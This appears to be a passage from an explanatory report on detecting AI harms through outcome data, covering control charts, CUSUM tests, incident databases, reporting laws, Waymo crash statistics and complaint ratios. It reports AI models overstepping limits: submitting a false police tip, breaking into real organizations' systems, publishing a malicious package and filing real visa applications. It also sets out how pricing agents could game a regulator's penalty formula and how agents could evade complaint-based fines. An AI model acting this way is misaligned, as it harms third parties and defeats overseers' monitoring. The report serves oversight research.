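| Warning | 1.58 | 6 of 7 | 1.45 | 4 of 7 |
| Penalty | 1.51 | 3 of 7 | 1.43 | 2 of 7 |
| Third seller | 1.33 | 0 of 7 | 1.29 | 0 of 7 |

With the first prompt, the penalty removed most of the overcharge and worked better than the warning. Adding a seller lowered prices the most, but an overseer usually can't create a competitor. Garra describes the results as exploratory, since they come from one model and few runs. The gap between the two prompts was no longer statistically significant under the penalty, but with seven runs each, a real difference could easily remain.

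The agents' plans contained no clear sign that the agents had noticed a regulator. They apparently charged less because high prices had become less profitable. The experiment therefore shows that a hidden penalty can lower prices, but not what would happen if a firm or its software knew the formula.

Agents could earn more under the penalty formula than these did. If both charged the monopoly price of 1.92 indefinitely, each would make about 34 per round and lose about 16 to the penalty. That leaves 18, less than the 22 each would make at the competitive price. But if both charged 1.65, which is 12 percent above the competitive price, each would make 29, lose 2 and keep 27. That is close to the most that two perfectly coordinated agents could earn under the penalty, and a firm that had read the formula could calculate the price in a spreadsheet.

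A stricter formula would shrink that gain, but the regulator also has to know the competitive price. Garra set the costs and the demand, and so could calculate it exactly. If a real regulator put it at 1.60 instead of 1.47, the agents could charge 1.60 forever without paying anything. In Ticino, the cartel's own bids had probably misled the officials who estimated what roads should cost.

Firms can also profit in ways that a penalty on prices doesn't cover. For example, a landlord's software could keep rents at the benchmark but recommend higher parking fees. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that tests that examine each bidder separately miss harm that appears only in how bids move together.

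If the harm is something other than a high price, a firm may be able to evade the measure at no cost. Suppose a regulator fined developers of shopping agents based on how many complaints they received. An agent optimized for profit after fines might learn to steer only the users who rarely complain. Complaints would fall, and the developer would keep most of the commissions.

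## How anomaly detection works and how large a harm must be to show

Anomaly detection is the search for departures from normal data. It is useful for overseeing AI systems because it doesn't require knowing in advance what kind of harm to look for. A faulty shopping agent, for example, might cause refunds, late deliveries or something nobody has thought of. But a harm will show up only if it is large compared with the normal variation in the data.

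### Control charts

The simplest tool is a control chart, which factories have long used to detect machine faults. The analyst takes a period that seems normal, calculates the mean and standard deviation, and sets alarm limits, usually three standard deviations from the mean. *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance*, from the software company JMP, explains that about 0.27 percent of harmless points fall outside such limits, so a false alarm comes once every 370 points on average. That is about one a year for a daily series and one every 31 years for a monthly series.

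Suppose shoppers who use AI agents normally request 10,000 refunds a month. If refunds occur independently and at a steady rate, the monthly count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean, in this case 100. The upper alarm limit is then 10,300. A faulty agent that adds 100 refunds a month raises the average to 10,100, which is about two standard deviations below the limit, so the alarm would go off in only about 2 percent of months.

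A smaller baseline makes the same kind of fault much easier to see. If there are normally 10 refunds a month, the standard deviation is about 3.2 and 20 refunds trigger the alarm. An agent that doubled the average to 20 would trigger it about half the time. In general, a harm has an even chance of triggering the alarm in a given month if it is about three times the square root of the baseline.

| Normal events per month | Extra events needed for an even chance of an alarm | Increase |
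|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 100 | 30 | 30% |
| 10,000 | 300 | 3% |
| 1,000,000 | 3,000 | 0.3% |

A larger series can reveal a smaller percentage increase, but more people have to suffer before it does.

Real counts usually vary more than a Poisson distribution allows. Refunds rise after Christmas, and one delayed container ship can cause hundreds at once. Suppose the true standard deviation in the large series is 300 instead of 100. If the analyst keeps the limit at 10,300, about 16 percent of harmless months will trigger the alarm, or about two a year. Raising the limit to 10,900 would make false alarms rare again, but the faulty agent's 100 extra refunds would trigger an alarm only about once in 22 years.

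### Adding up small excesses

A control chart judges each month separately, so it wastes the information in a long run of slightly high months. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test keeps a running total of the excess:

new total = old total + this month's count − baseline − allowance

If the total is negative, the analyst resets it to zero. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that the best allowance is half the increase one wants to detect. To detect 100 extra refunds a month, the analyst subtracts the baseline of 10,000 plus an allowance of 50, or 10,050, from each count. In harmless months the total tends to fall back to zero, while the faulty agent raises it by an average of 50 a month. At that rate it reaches the alarm limit of 500 in about ten months, though in this invented example the alarm comes a little sooner.

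| Month | Refunds | Refunds minus 10,050 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,120 | +70 | 70 |
| 2 | 9,940 | −110 | 0 |
| 3 | 10,210 | +160 | 160 |
| 4 | 10,080 | +30 | 190 |
| 5 | 10,170 | +120 | 310 |
| 6 | 10,020 | −30 | 280 |
| 7 | 10,190 | +140 | 420 |
| 8 | 10,150 | +100 | 520 (alarm) |

No month came near 10,300, so the control chart would not have raised an alarm. The overseer can also use the running total to estimate when the problem began, which is just after the total last stood at zero. Here the estimate is month 3, and if a developer released a new model that month, the overseer would have good reason to ask about it.

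The next table applies the average delays that JMP gives to the refund example. Both methods watch for decreases as well as increases.

| Extra refunds per month | Months to an alarm, control chart | Months to an alarm, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 370 | 465 |
| 25 | 281 | 139 |
| 50 | 155 | 38 |
| 100 | 44 | 10 |
| 200 | 6 | 4 |
| 300 | 2 | 3 |

With 100 extra refunds a month, the CUSUM test signals a change after about 1,000 of them, compared with 4,400 for the control chart. With 50 a month, the CUSUM test still takes more than three years. A control chart detects large, sudden changes slightly sooner, so analysts often run both.

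These delays hold only if one month's count has no bearing on the next. In practice, high months tend to come in runs. Bourazas gives the example of a CUSUM test that should produce a false alarm every 200 observations. If neighboring observations have a correlation of 0.5, it produces one every 38. The usual remedy is to predict each observation from the one before it and monitor only the prediction errors. But with a correlation of 0.5, the prediction absorbs half of any lasting increase after the first month, including one caused by a faulty agent.

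### Watching thousands of series

An overseer who doesn't know where a harm will appear has to watch many series at once, and each can produce false alarms. Since 2007, Imperial College London has run a system that uses CUSUM tests to compare deaths in English hospitals with the number expected, given the patients' ages and illnesses. It covers 122 diagnoses and procedures at about 135 hospital trusts, or some 16,500 series. If each series were instead tracked with a control chart that flagged only monthly counts more than three standard deviations above the expected number, there would be about 270 false alarms a year.

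Imperial set its limits much higher, so that each series has a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm in a year. Cecil, Bottle and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, calculate that this still allows about 17 false alarms a year, so chance alone may explain 49 (19 percent) of the 255 alerts between January 2011 and November 2013. But an early alert also helped start the investigation that uncovered severe failings in emergency care at Stafford Hospital.

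*National hospital mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) examined the causes of 154 alerts that the regulator pursued. The hospitals' own reviews found care that could be better in 69 percent of cases and failings that might have affected patients' outcomes in 25 percent. In 14 percent, the only problem was how the hospital had coded its records. The 69 percent is weaker evidence than it looks because the study had no comparison group of hospitals without alerts, and a review of two dozen patients' notes would probably find something to improve at many of them. The 25 percent is a better guide, although the hospitals were judging themselves.

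The system is also slow, taking a median of 15 weeks from crossing the limit to sending the hospital a letter. Cecil and colleagues found that deaths began falling immediately after the limit was crossed, before the letters arrived. Some hospitals may have spotted the problem themselves, but a series often crosses a limit partly by chance, and deaths would then tend to fall without any intervention. A regulator that warns an AI developer and then sees complaints fall should allow for the same effect.

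Stricter limits make small harms even harder to detect. If an overseer watched 16,500 series like the one with 10,000 refunds and wanted only one false alarm a year across all of them, it would need to set each limit about 4.4 standard deviations above the mean. On a control chart, the agent that added 100 refunds a month would then trigger an alarm about once in 250 years.

Dividing the data more finely can help if the harm is concentrated. Suppose the 10,000 refunds fall into 1,000 product categories with 10 each, and all 100 extra refunds are for one kind of washing machine. That category jumps from 10 to 110, which is easy to spot. But three or four harmless categories a month would also reach 20 by chance, and the overseer would have to investigate those too. If the harm is spread thinly, the overseer should combine series instead. An agent that added 100 refunds in each of 100 similar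 regions would raise the total from 1,000,000 to 1,010,000, an increase of ten standard deviations if the regions' normal fluctuations were unrelated.

Complaints can also narrow the search. Brazil's competition authority had hundreds of complaints about local gasoline cartels and used screens to pick ten to investigate. It found direct evidence of collusion in six (Abrantes-Metz, 2014, *Recent Successes of Screens for Conspiracies and Manipulations*).

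### When nothing has happened yet

Some harms are so rare that the series contains only zeros. If an event has probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance is 5 percent when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. After *n* trials without an event, one can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 3 ÷ *n*, but not that it is zero.

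For example, if shopping agents have made 3 million purchases without emptying anyone's bank account, the true rate could still be as high as one in a million. At 100 million purchases a month, that rate would mean 100 emptied accounts a month.

The same arithmetic is much more worrying for a severe harm. Suppose an AI system runs electricity grids and an overseer wants to be confident that the chance of a nationwide blackout is below one in 1,000 per grid per year. The overseer would need 3,000 years of operation without a blackout, added up across all grids. Even if 50 countries used the system, that would take 60 years. The developer would presumably update the model many times before then, and each major update would weaken the evidence from earlier versions. A single blackout would be enough to detect the harm, but only after it had happened.

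The rule also assumes that the trials are independent. If the same heat wave would make every copy of a model fail, a million copies running through a year without a heat wave may be closer to one trial than to a million.

### Financial markets

Stock market regulators have more detailed data than almost any other overseer. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes a database that follows each order for shares or listed options from its origin, through any changes, to its execution or cancellation. The database took in 154 trillion events in 2024. An older system covers only completed trades, so it misses the canceled orders that investigators need to detect spoofing, in which traders place orders they don't intend to fill to create a false impression of demand.

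Since January 2026 the rules no longer require the database to collect customers' names. Regulators can still follow one customer's orders across several brokers, but they have to ask the brokers who the customer is. FINRA, the industry's own regulator, runs hundreds of surveillance algorithms on trading data, according to its *Our World-Class Platforms Analyze Data, Expose Fraud, Protect Investors*. Trading data is richer than ordinary outcome data because it includes orders that never became trades, but it still doesn't show why a trading program placed an order.

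The best-known success of screening in finance used much simpler data. Libor was a benchmark interest rate calculated from banks' daily estimates of what they would pay to borrow. In 2008 the Wall Street Journal reported, based partly on a statistical screen, that banks might be keeping it artificially low. Abrantes-Metz, who also led the study of perch prices, soon published signs of possible collusion dating from well before the financial crisis. Her analysis took less than a week. By October 2014 banks had paid more than $6 billion in fines over Libor and similar benchmarks.

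She stresses that reporters and academics flagged the problem before any authority did. They did so well before the fines, but the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had already heard from an insider. Transcripts it released in 2012 show that a Barclays employee told one of its analysts in April 2008, days before the first article, that the bank was not reporting honest rates. The screens did make the suspicion public, and they didn't depend on an insider being candid.

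Some patterns in the banks' estimates are hard to explain innocently. Abrantes-Metz describes how most banks went from submitting different Libor estimates to identical ones within a couple of days. For another benchmark, one group of banks submitted identical figures only on the three days when contracts based on it were due to reset, while other banks' figures still differed. She considers explicit collusion much more likely than tacit collusion in that case. That seems right, but she altered the numbers to hide which benchmark it was, so other economists cannot check them. She also works as an expert in such lawsuits.

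AI traders could harm a market without leaving an obvious anomaly in its data. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which some speculators have information about an asset's value. When these speculators compete, they trade heavily on their information, which moves the price toward the true value and reduces their profit. The researchers replaced the speculators with programs that learned by trial and error, and these programs kept their profits above the competitive level without any agreement, communication or intent.

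Dou and colleagues identify two ways this happens. When many investors pay little attention to information and there is little random trading, the programs use price triggers. An unusual price suggests that someone has traded too aggressively, and the others respond by trading aggressively themselves. In other conditions the cause is "over-pruning", in which a program tries an aggressive trade, loses money by bad luck, and never tries that strategy again. If this happens to all the programs, none of them trades aggressively.

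An overseer could easily miss both price triggers and over-pruning. The programs' orders would be genuine but smaller than competition would produce, and the overseer couldn't tell how much smaller without knowing what information the programs had. Price triggers might produce bursts of heavy trading after unusual prices, but over-pruning would not. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the damage as less informative prices and lower liquidity, meaning that investors find it harder to trade without moving the price. Few investors would notice this, and even fewer would complain.

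Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion requires an agreement. This is a fair objection to the word, and it matters legally, but other investors would lose the same amount whether or not the behavior is called collusion.

Ranking traders by their number of alarms could also lead an overseer to investigate market manipulators last. Zheng (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, trained three kinds of trading agent: one that exploited price differences, one that manipulated the market and one that followed the herd. The herd-followers produced the most frequent but shortest episodes of market stress, while the manipulators produced the fewest and longest.

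### Loan decisions

U.S. law requires most mortgage lenders to report each application, their decision, and the applicant's race, sex and income. Regulators use these reports to look for lenders that turn down one group much more often than another. The reports cover decisions made by software as well as people, so regulators can also use them to check AI systems that score applicants.

A gap in outcomes between groups does not prove discrimination. Suppose a lender approves everyone with a credit score above 680 and no one else. If 70 of 100 applicants in group A and 50 of 100 in group B score above 680, the approval rates differ by 20 percentage points, even though the lender treated people with equal scores equally. Discrimination can also occur without a gap. If 80 of the 100 applicants in group B qualified and the lender wrongly rejected ten of them, it would approve 70 percent of both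 groups.

Analysts can compare applicants with similar incomes, debts and credit scores, although the public American data omit the scores. The lender may still have relied on a legitimate factor missing from the data. Credit scores may also reflect earlier discrimination, so adjusting for them could hide part of the harm.

Repayment records do not reliably show whether a lender holds one group to a higher standard. A higher standard for group B should make its accepted borrowers default less often, but a default rate is an average over all accepted borrowers, while the standard affects only those near the borderline. Suppose a lender accepts anyone with a default risk of 10 percent or less. In group A, half the accepted borrowers have a 2 percent risk and half have an 8 percent risk, for an average of 5 percent. In group B, four-fifths have a 2 percent risk and the rest have an 8 percent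 risk, for an average of 3.2 percent. Group B defaults less often even though the standard is the same. If the lender instead rejected anyone in group B with a risk above 6 percent, and those it accepted all had a 5 percent risk, both groups would average 5 percent, and their default rates would not reveal the discrimination.

The number of applicants matters too. If a lender turns down about 30 percent of 200 applicants in each group, chance alone can produce a gap of 9 percentage points between the groups' denial rates. With 20,000 applicants in each group, chance rarely produces a gap above 0.9 points. A small lender can therefore discriminate substantially without standing out, while a very large one will often have a gap too big to be chance but that may have an innocent cause.

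### Harm that spreads slowly

To recognize an anomaly, an overseer needs an earlier period or an unaffected group for comparison. If a whole industry gradually adopts the same software, the overseer may have neither.

Suppose faulty shopping agents spread slowly, so that the number of extra refunds they cause grows by 10 each month. After five years they cause 600 extra refunds a month, an increase of 6 percent. Many analysts regularly update their baseline to allow for ordinary growth. If the baseline is the average of the previous 12 months, each new count is typically only 65 above it, far below the 300 needed for an alarm. The control chart would raise an alarm in about 1 percent of months, so there is roughly an even chance that it would raise none in five years.

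Keeping the original baseline would solve that problem. A CUSUM test is suited to gradual drift, as JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts* points out, and with a fixed baseline of 10,000 it would usually raise the alarm in a little over a year. But it would also raise the alarm if people bought more online. Dividing refunds by purchases would correct for that, but not for a gradual change in what people buy or how readily they return it.

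A comparison group could separate the software from these other causes. The economists who studied German gasoline could compare stations that seemed to have adopted pricing software with stations that had not. If every station had adopted it gradually, there would have been no structural break to date the change and eventually no station left without the software. An overseer who knows when each firm switched can compare early adopters with late ones for a while. Even then, the late adopters may have raised their prices because their competitors had, which would make the software's effect look smaller than it was.

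## What can be learned by counting incidents

Control charts and similar tests need a normal level to compare with, but an incident count can start from a single event that nobody would accept as normal, such as a crash or a false report to the police. Counting incidents therefore suits severe or unusual harms, which may be too rare to noticeably change any total. But an event is counted only if somebody notices it, connects it with an AI system and reports it. So far, the system's own developer has often been the one to do this.

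### A false tip in Philadelphia

At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, submitted a false tip to the Philadelphia police's website for unsolved murders. The tip claimed that the sender had seen someone "matching the description" in the area at the time. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the model was generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data and making purchases, but not submitting forms.

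The tip went to spam and never reached homicide detectives. Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on September 28, and told the police on October 7. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police checked the website's tip records and found the submission only after Anthropic told them. Anthropic described the case two days later in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Rijo (2026) says in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that most of the cases in that document came from a review of transcripts, the logs of what a model did in each run. The Philadelphia tip very probably did too.

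The police had the outcome data, but it didn't help them. A tip made up by a model looks like one made up by a person, and a site that invites tips from strangers presumably gets some that people made up. An overseer with access to every police record could have counted July's spam without learning that any of it came from an AI system.

### How events drop out of the count

Victims often don't notice incidents. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during cybersecurity tests. In one case, Claude published a malicious software package that was available for about an hour and was installed on 15 real systems. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic said that none of the affected organizations had detected the intrusions. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) puts the number at two of the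 three in its headline.

Developers can be slow to notice as well. A letter to Anthropic published by the office of US Rep. Casar points out that one intrusion happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The review missed a fourth intrusion, from January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it came to light in August, while staff were assembling transcripts for an outside organization.

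Someone who notices a harm must also connect it to an AI system. The Philadelphia police could not have done that from the tip alone. A shopper who receives the wrong washing machine may blame the shop or decide the request was unclear.

Somebody then has to report the event. Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies mostly decide for themselves how, when and what to report. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI policy research organization GovAI, notes that the public learned of the recent break-ins from independent researchers and from disclosures by AI companies, victims and government testers. Several jurisdictions already had reporting requirements at the time.

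Finally, whoever keeps the count has to decide what one incident is. In May and August 2026, another Anthropic model sent 20 visa applications to the US State Department. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but when the copy failed to load, it found the real form online and submitted that instead (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). A database could reasonably record this as one incident, as two (one for each month), or as 20.

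Harmful incidents go uncounted when users don't notice them, don't suspect the agent, or don't complain, and these losses multiply. Suppose a shopping agent makes 1,000 purchases that its users did not want. If users notice half of them, suspect the agent in a fifth of those cases, and complain in a tenth of the cases where they suspect it, the regulator receives 10 complaints. If a news story then raises that last share to three-tenths, the regulator will receive 30, although the agent's behavior has not changed.

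### Databases and legal duties in December 2026

A nonprofit runs the best-known public collection, the AI Incident Database. Anyone can submit a press article or other report about an event in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Editors decide whether it qualifies and group reports of the same event. They don't investigate, so they often use words like "reportedly" and "allegedly" in their summaries. The incidents are numbered, and one from July 2025 is number 1186.

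A single entry can cover many events. Incident 1186 combines five reports that at least six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, had exposed users' shared conversations to search engines, with more than 100,000 conversations exposed in total. Incident 734 is an audit in which leading chatbots repeated Russian disinformation in a third of cases. Each would add one to a yearly total, as would a single wrongful arrest.

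The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software instead of editors to scan the world's news every day, pick out articles that seem to describe harm from AI, and group articles about the same event. It produces hundreds of entries a month, far more than the AI Incident Database, and also covers hazards, meaning events that could have led to harm but did not. Neither collection can include an event that nobody has written about.

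Laws could fill that gap by making companies report. The table shows where the main duties stand in December 2026.

| Duty | Status | What companies must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | In force since August 2025 | Serious incidents, such as deaths or disrupted infrastructure | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days for a first report under a voluntary code |
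| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring | Not before December 2027 | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | "Critical safety incidents" with the largest models | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| White House demand | Since October 2026, with no stated penalty | Incidents involving a company's models | Immediately |
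| US crash-reporting order | In force since 2021 | Crashes with an automated driving system in use | 5 days if serious, monthly for most others |

The EU's duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems was due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed its rules for those systems, so the duty applies to almost nothing for now. New York has also passed the RAISE Act, which covers the largest models, takes effect in January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

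Most known incidents fall below the reporting thresholds. California's law covers a loss of control that kills or injures someone, harm on a catastrophic scale, and a model that deceives its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. According to GovAI, state officials said the incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did not meet the threshold. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but EU law does not require an independent investigation. California keeps the reports confidential. From 2027 the state will publish a yearly summary without names, so outsiders won't be able to match its incidents with those in the public databases.

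The White House acted after Anthropic told it about the visa applications and the other misused websites. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, said notification was "not optional," but its statement named no penalty for failing to notify. The task force later asked a Pentagon official to design a reporting process. By then the Philadelphia police had known about the false tip for several days. The tip caused no injury or damage, so none of the earlier duties would clearly have required Anthropic to report it.

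### Why counts are not rates

Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, found 233 incidents from 2024 in the AI Incident Database, 56 percent more than from 2023. The count can rise without AI becoming more dangerous if people use it more. OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at 100 million in November 2023 and 300 million in December 2024. If use of AI in general grew anywhere near that fast, incidents per use fell. Journalists were also writing much more about AI by then, which would have raised the count even if nothing else had changed.

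Searching more thoroughly for incidents also raises the count. Anthropic says it is still searching its transcripts and will report whatever else it finds. It could therefore disclose more incidents next year than this year even if its models behave better.

Dividing incidents by exposure (the amount of use) solves the problem only if exposure is limited to use in which an incident could happen. Anthropic's first search for break-ins covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three, or one in 47,000. Its second covered about 481 million and found four, or one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, but the first search had already found three of the four incidents. The second search included many runs that could not reach an outside system. Only 9.2 million transcripts contained possible signs of internet access, and dividing by those gives a rate of one in 2.3 million.

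A test with a known number of runs gives a cleaner rate. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran a hacking exercise 43 times with the model Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organizations in nine of the runs. That is 21 percent, and with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be between 11 and 35 percent. But the testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards and asked it to break into something, so the rate is very weak evidence about ordinary use.

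### Driverless cars as the favorable case

Driverless taxis avoid most of these difficulties. A crash leaves damage, and usually a witness. The car has its operator's name on the side, so it is clear whose software was driving. The operator has to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, within five days if, for example, someone died or went to the hospital. Crashes that only damage property generally go into a monthly report if the damage exceeds $1,000.

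NHTSA's order does not require companies to report how far their cars drive, and the agency warns against comparing companies by their number of crashes. Waymo, the largest American operator, publishes its mileage anyway. Decades of statistics on human drivers are also available for comparison.

Waymo's latest analysis covers more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo's cars were in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been. The obvious objection is that Waymo made the calculation itself, but its researchers have published their methods in scientific journals, so critics can check which choices affect the result.

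Researchers must choose how to count human crashes that nobody reported. NHTSA estimates that about 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to police. Waymo's researchers have therefore divided the police figure by 0.68, which raises the human crash rate by 47 percent. This correction is reasonable, since Waymo has to report even minor crashes. Without it, an 82 percent reduction would be about 74 percent, so the conclusion that Waymo's crash rate is lower doesn't depend on it.

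Another objection is that a driverless car has no driver to injure and carries nobody between rides, so some crashes that would have hurt a human driver hurt no one. That is a benefit, but it doesn't show that the software drives better. Crashes in which an airbag inflates are a fairer comparison. In a 2025 paper covering 56.7 million miles, Waymo's researchers found that those had fallen by about four-fifths too.

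Freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so a company that adds freeway trips will lower its crash rate without driving any better. Comparing that rate with the human one is misleading unless the human rate is adjusted for the same mix of roads. The human average also includes drunk drivers and people in old cars with worse brakes. A 2024 study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo addressed the difference in cars by also comparing Waymo with drivers of recent models. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had two liability claims for bodily injury, while human drivers would have been expected to have 26. The reduction was almost as large when compared with drivers of recent models.

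Even 270 million miles is too little driving for a useful comparison of death rates. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it was at least as safe as American drivers. (This is the rule of three applied to about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.) Waymo's cars have already been in fatal crashes, including one in San Francisco in January 2025 in which a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles, among them an empty Waymo. Human drivers would have had about three deaths over 270 million miles, and numbers that small can't show much about who drives more safely.

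Crash counts also leave out dangerous driving that ends without a crash. In November 2026, California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt and nothing was hit, in which case the incident would not have counted toward its crash rate.

With those limits, there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer injuries than human drivers. It is probably the best evidence that outcome data can currently provide about any AI system, and producing it required a reporting order, a company willing to publish its mileage, and a very long record of human driving.

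### Chatbots and general agents

Incident counts for chatbots and agents are hard to turn into rates because only the companies know how many conversations their chatbots have, and how many of those concern, say, the dose of a medicine. The number of users is sometimes public. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) mentions that Meta's Muse quickly reached more than four million. But one user may ask an agent to book a flight twice a year while another lets it answer email all day, so incidents per user would reflect how people use a product as much as how safe it is.

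There is also no good human comparison, because nobody records how often human assistants order the wrong thing or fill in a form they should have left alone. Even if an overseer somehow learned that one in 5,000 of an agent's purchases was unwanted, it couldn't tell whether users would have done better by themselves.

A regulator could obtain the missing denominator without seeing any company's logs by requiring suppliers to publish how many purchases, forms and messages their agents complete each month. This would be much less demanding than requiring access to the logs. None of the duties in the table above includes this requirement.

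It would not help with models that anyone can download, because no company counts incidents involving them. Matias and Zhang write that developers had released hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools by early 2026, and that half of the agents people downloaded could operate in unconstrained environments. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that downloadable models could power a computer worm, a program that spreads itself between machines. Their worm changed its strategy as it spread. Victims might report such a worm, but no developer would have a transcript to search, as Anthropic had for the Philadelphia tip.

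### What drug regulators do without exposure

For decades, drug regulators have collected reports of suspected side effects from doctors and patients, often without knowing how many people took the drug. They therefore compare the reports for different drugs. A side effect that makes up an unusually large share of one drug's reports deserves a closer look.

The usual measure is the proportional reporting ratio. The table applies it to invented complaints about shopping agents.

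| | Unwanted purchases | All other complaints | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | *a* = 20 | *b* = 180 | 200 |
| All other agents | *c* = 100 | *d* = 4,900 | 5,000 |

proportional reporting ratio = [*a* ÷ (*a* + *b*)] ÷ [*c* ÷ (*c* + *d*)]

Unwanted purchases make up 10 percent of the complaints about Agent A (20 of 200) and 2 percent of those about the others (100 of 5,000), a ratio of 5.

Stephen Evans, Patrick Waller and Susan Davis proposed in 2001 that regulators should treat a combination of drug and side effect as a signal if there are at least three reports, the ratio is at least 2, and the chi-squared statistic, which tests whether chance could explain the excess, is at least 4. Agent A passes easily, with a chi-squared statistic above 50. When Evans and his colleagues tried the rule on 15 drugs that were new to the British market, they got 481 signals. About 70 percent were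 side effects that doctors already knew about, which shows that the method picks up real effects. Another 13 percent came from the illness the drug was treating, and 17 percent needed further investigation.

Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that, in the median study, 94 percent of side effects went unreported, or about 17 cases for every report. Such underreporting does not change the ratio if people fail to report all kinds of harm equally often, because *a* and *b* shrink by the same proportion. The ratio also stays the same if Agent A's customers are simply more likely to complain than other customers.

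Publicity about one particular harm distorts the ratio. In 2007 the maker of a thyroid medicine sold in New Zealand changed the tablets' appearance and inactive ingredients but not the drug itself. Kate Faasse and colleagues found that reports of side effects rose from 14 in the previous 30 years to more than 1,400 in the next 18 months. After television programs about the tablets, reports rose most for the symptoms that the programs had mentioned. In the example, suppose a news story about Agent A prompts 40 more users to report unwanted purchases they had previously ignored. Then *a* becomes 60, and the ratio rises from 5 to 12.5.

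Publicity can also hide a signal. If the story is about a competitor and brings in 900 reports of unwanted purchases by that company's agent, *c* rises to 1,000. The share among the other agents is then about 17 percent, and Agent A's ratio drops to 0.6 even though its own 20 complaints have not changed. An analyst can guard against this by recalculating the ratio without the competitor, or by using only complaints from before the story.

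Even without publicity, the ratio does not measure risk. Suppose Agent A made 20 million purchases and the other agents made 100 million. Both then had one reported unwanted purchase per million, so on this evidence Agent A is no riskier. Its ratio is 5 because it gets fewer complaints of other kinds, 9 per million purchases compared with 49 for its competitors. The ratio can therefore make a good product with one ordinary fault look worse than a bad product with many faults. It can also hide risk. If Agent A were ten times worse than its competitors in every respect, all its complaints would rise in proportion and the ratio would be 1.

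This is still a sensible way for an overseer with no exposure data to choose what to ask about first. The public form that British regulators have opened for complaints about AI agents could supply all four numbers if people name the product and the regulators sort the complaints consistently. Recording the date of each complaint would also help, because a ratio that jumps just after a developer updates its model is more suspicious than one that has always been high. But the comparison works only if the agents fail independently. If most of them run on the same underlying model, a fault in that model will increase unwanted purchases by both Agent A and its competitors, and the ratio will stay close to 1.

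## What must be added to a flag before it becomes a finding

A screen or a surge of complaints can show an overseer where to look, but a court needs evidence of what particular firms did. In cartel cases, investigators have usually obtained that evidence from seized documents and confessions.

### The South African cement case

South Africa's cement cartel is the standard example of a screen that led to a successful case. Harrington and Imhof write that screening produced the evidence for a surprise raid, which led members to confess. *Summary of Cement Cross Border Cartel in SACU*, by UNCTAD, the UN trade and development body, describes what the investigators found. The apartheid government had let cement producers collude legally since the 1940s. When the exemption ended in 1995, they continued in secret. One producer, PPC, then took more than its agreed share, which set off a price war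 in 1996. In 1998 the producers met in Port Shepstone, restored the old shares and agreed to raise prices every January and July, with PPC going first.

An outsider with good data might have noticed the steady market shares and regular price increases. But firms that follow a leader can produce the same pattern without meeting.

The Competition Commission opened its investigation in June 2008 and raided four producers a year later. PPC then applied for leniency and implicated the others. Two of them, AfriSam and Lafarge, admitted breaking the law and paid about 125 million and 149 million rand, according to Engineering News' *Tribunal dismisses cement industry cartel case against NPC* (2019). These were settlements, although Harrington and Imhof call them convictions.

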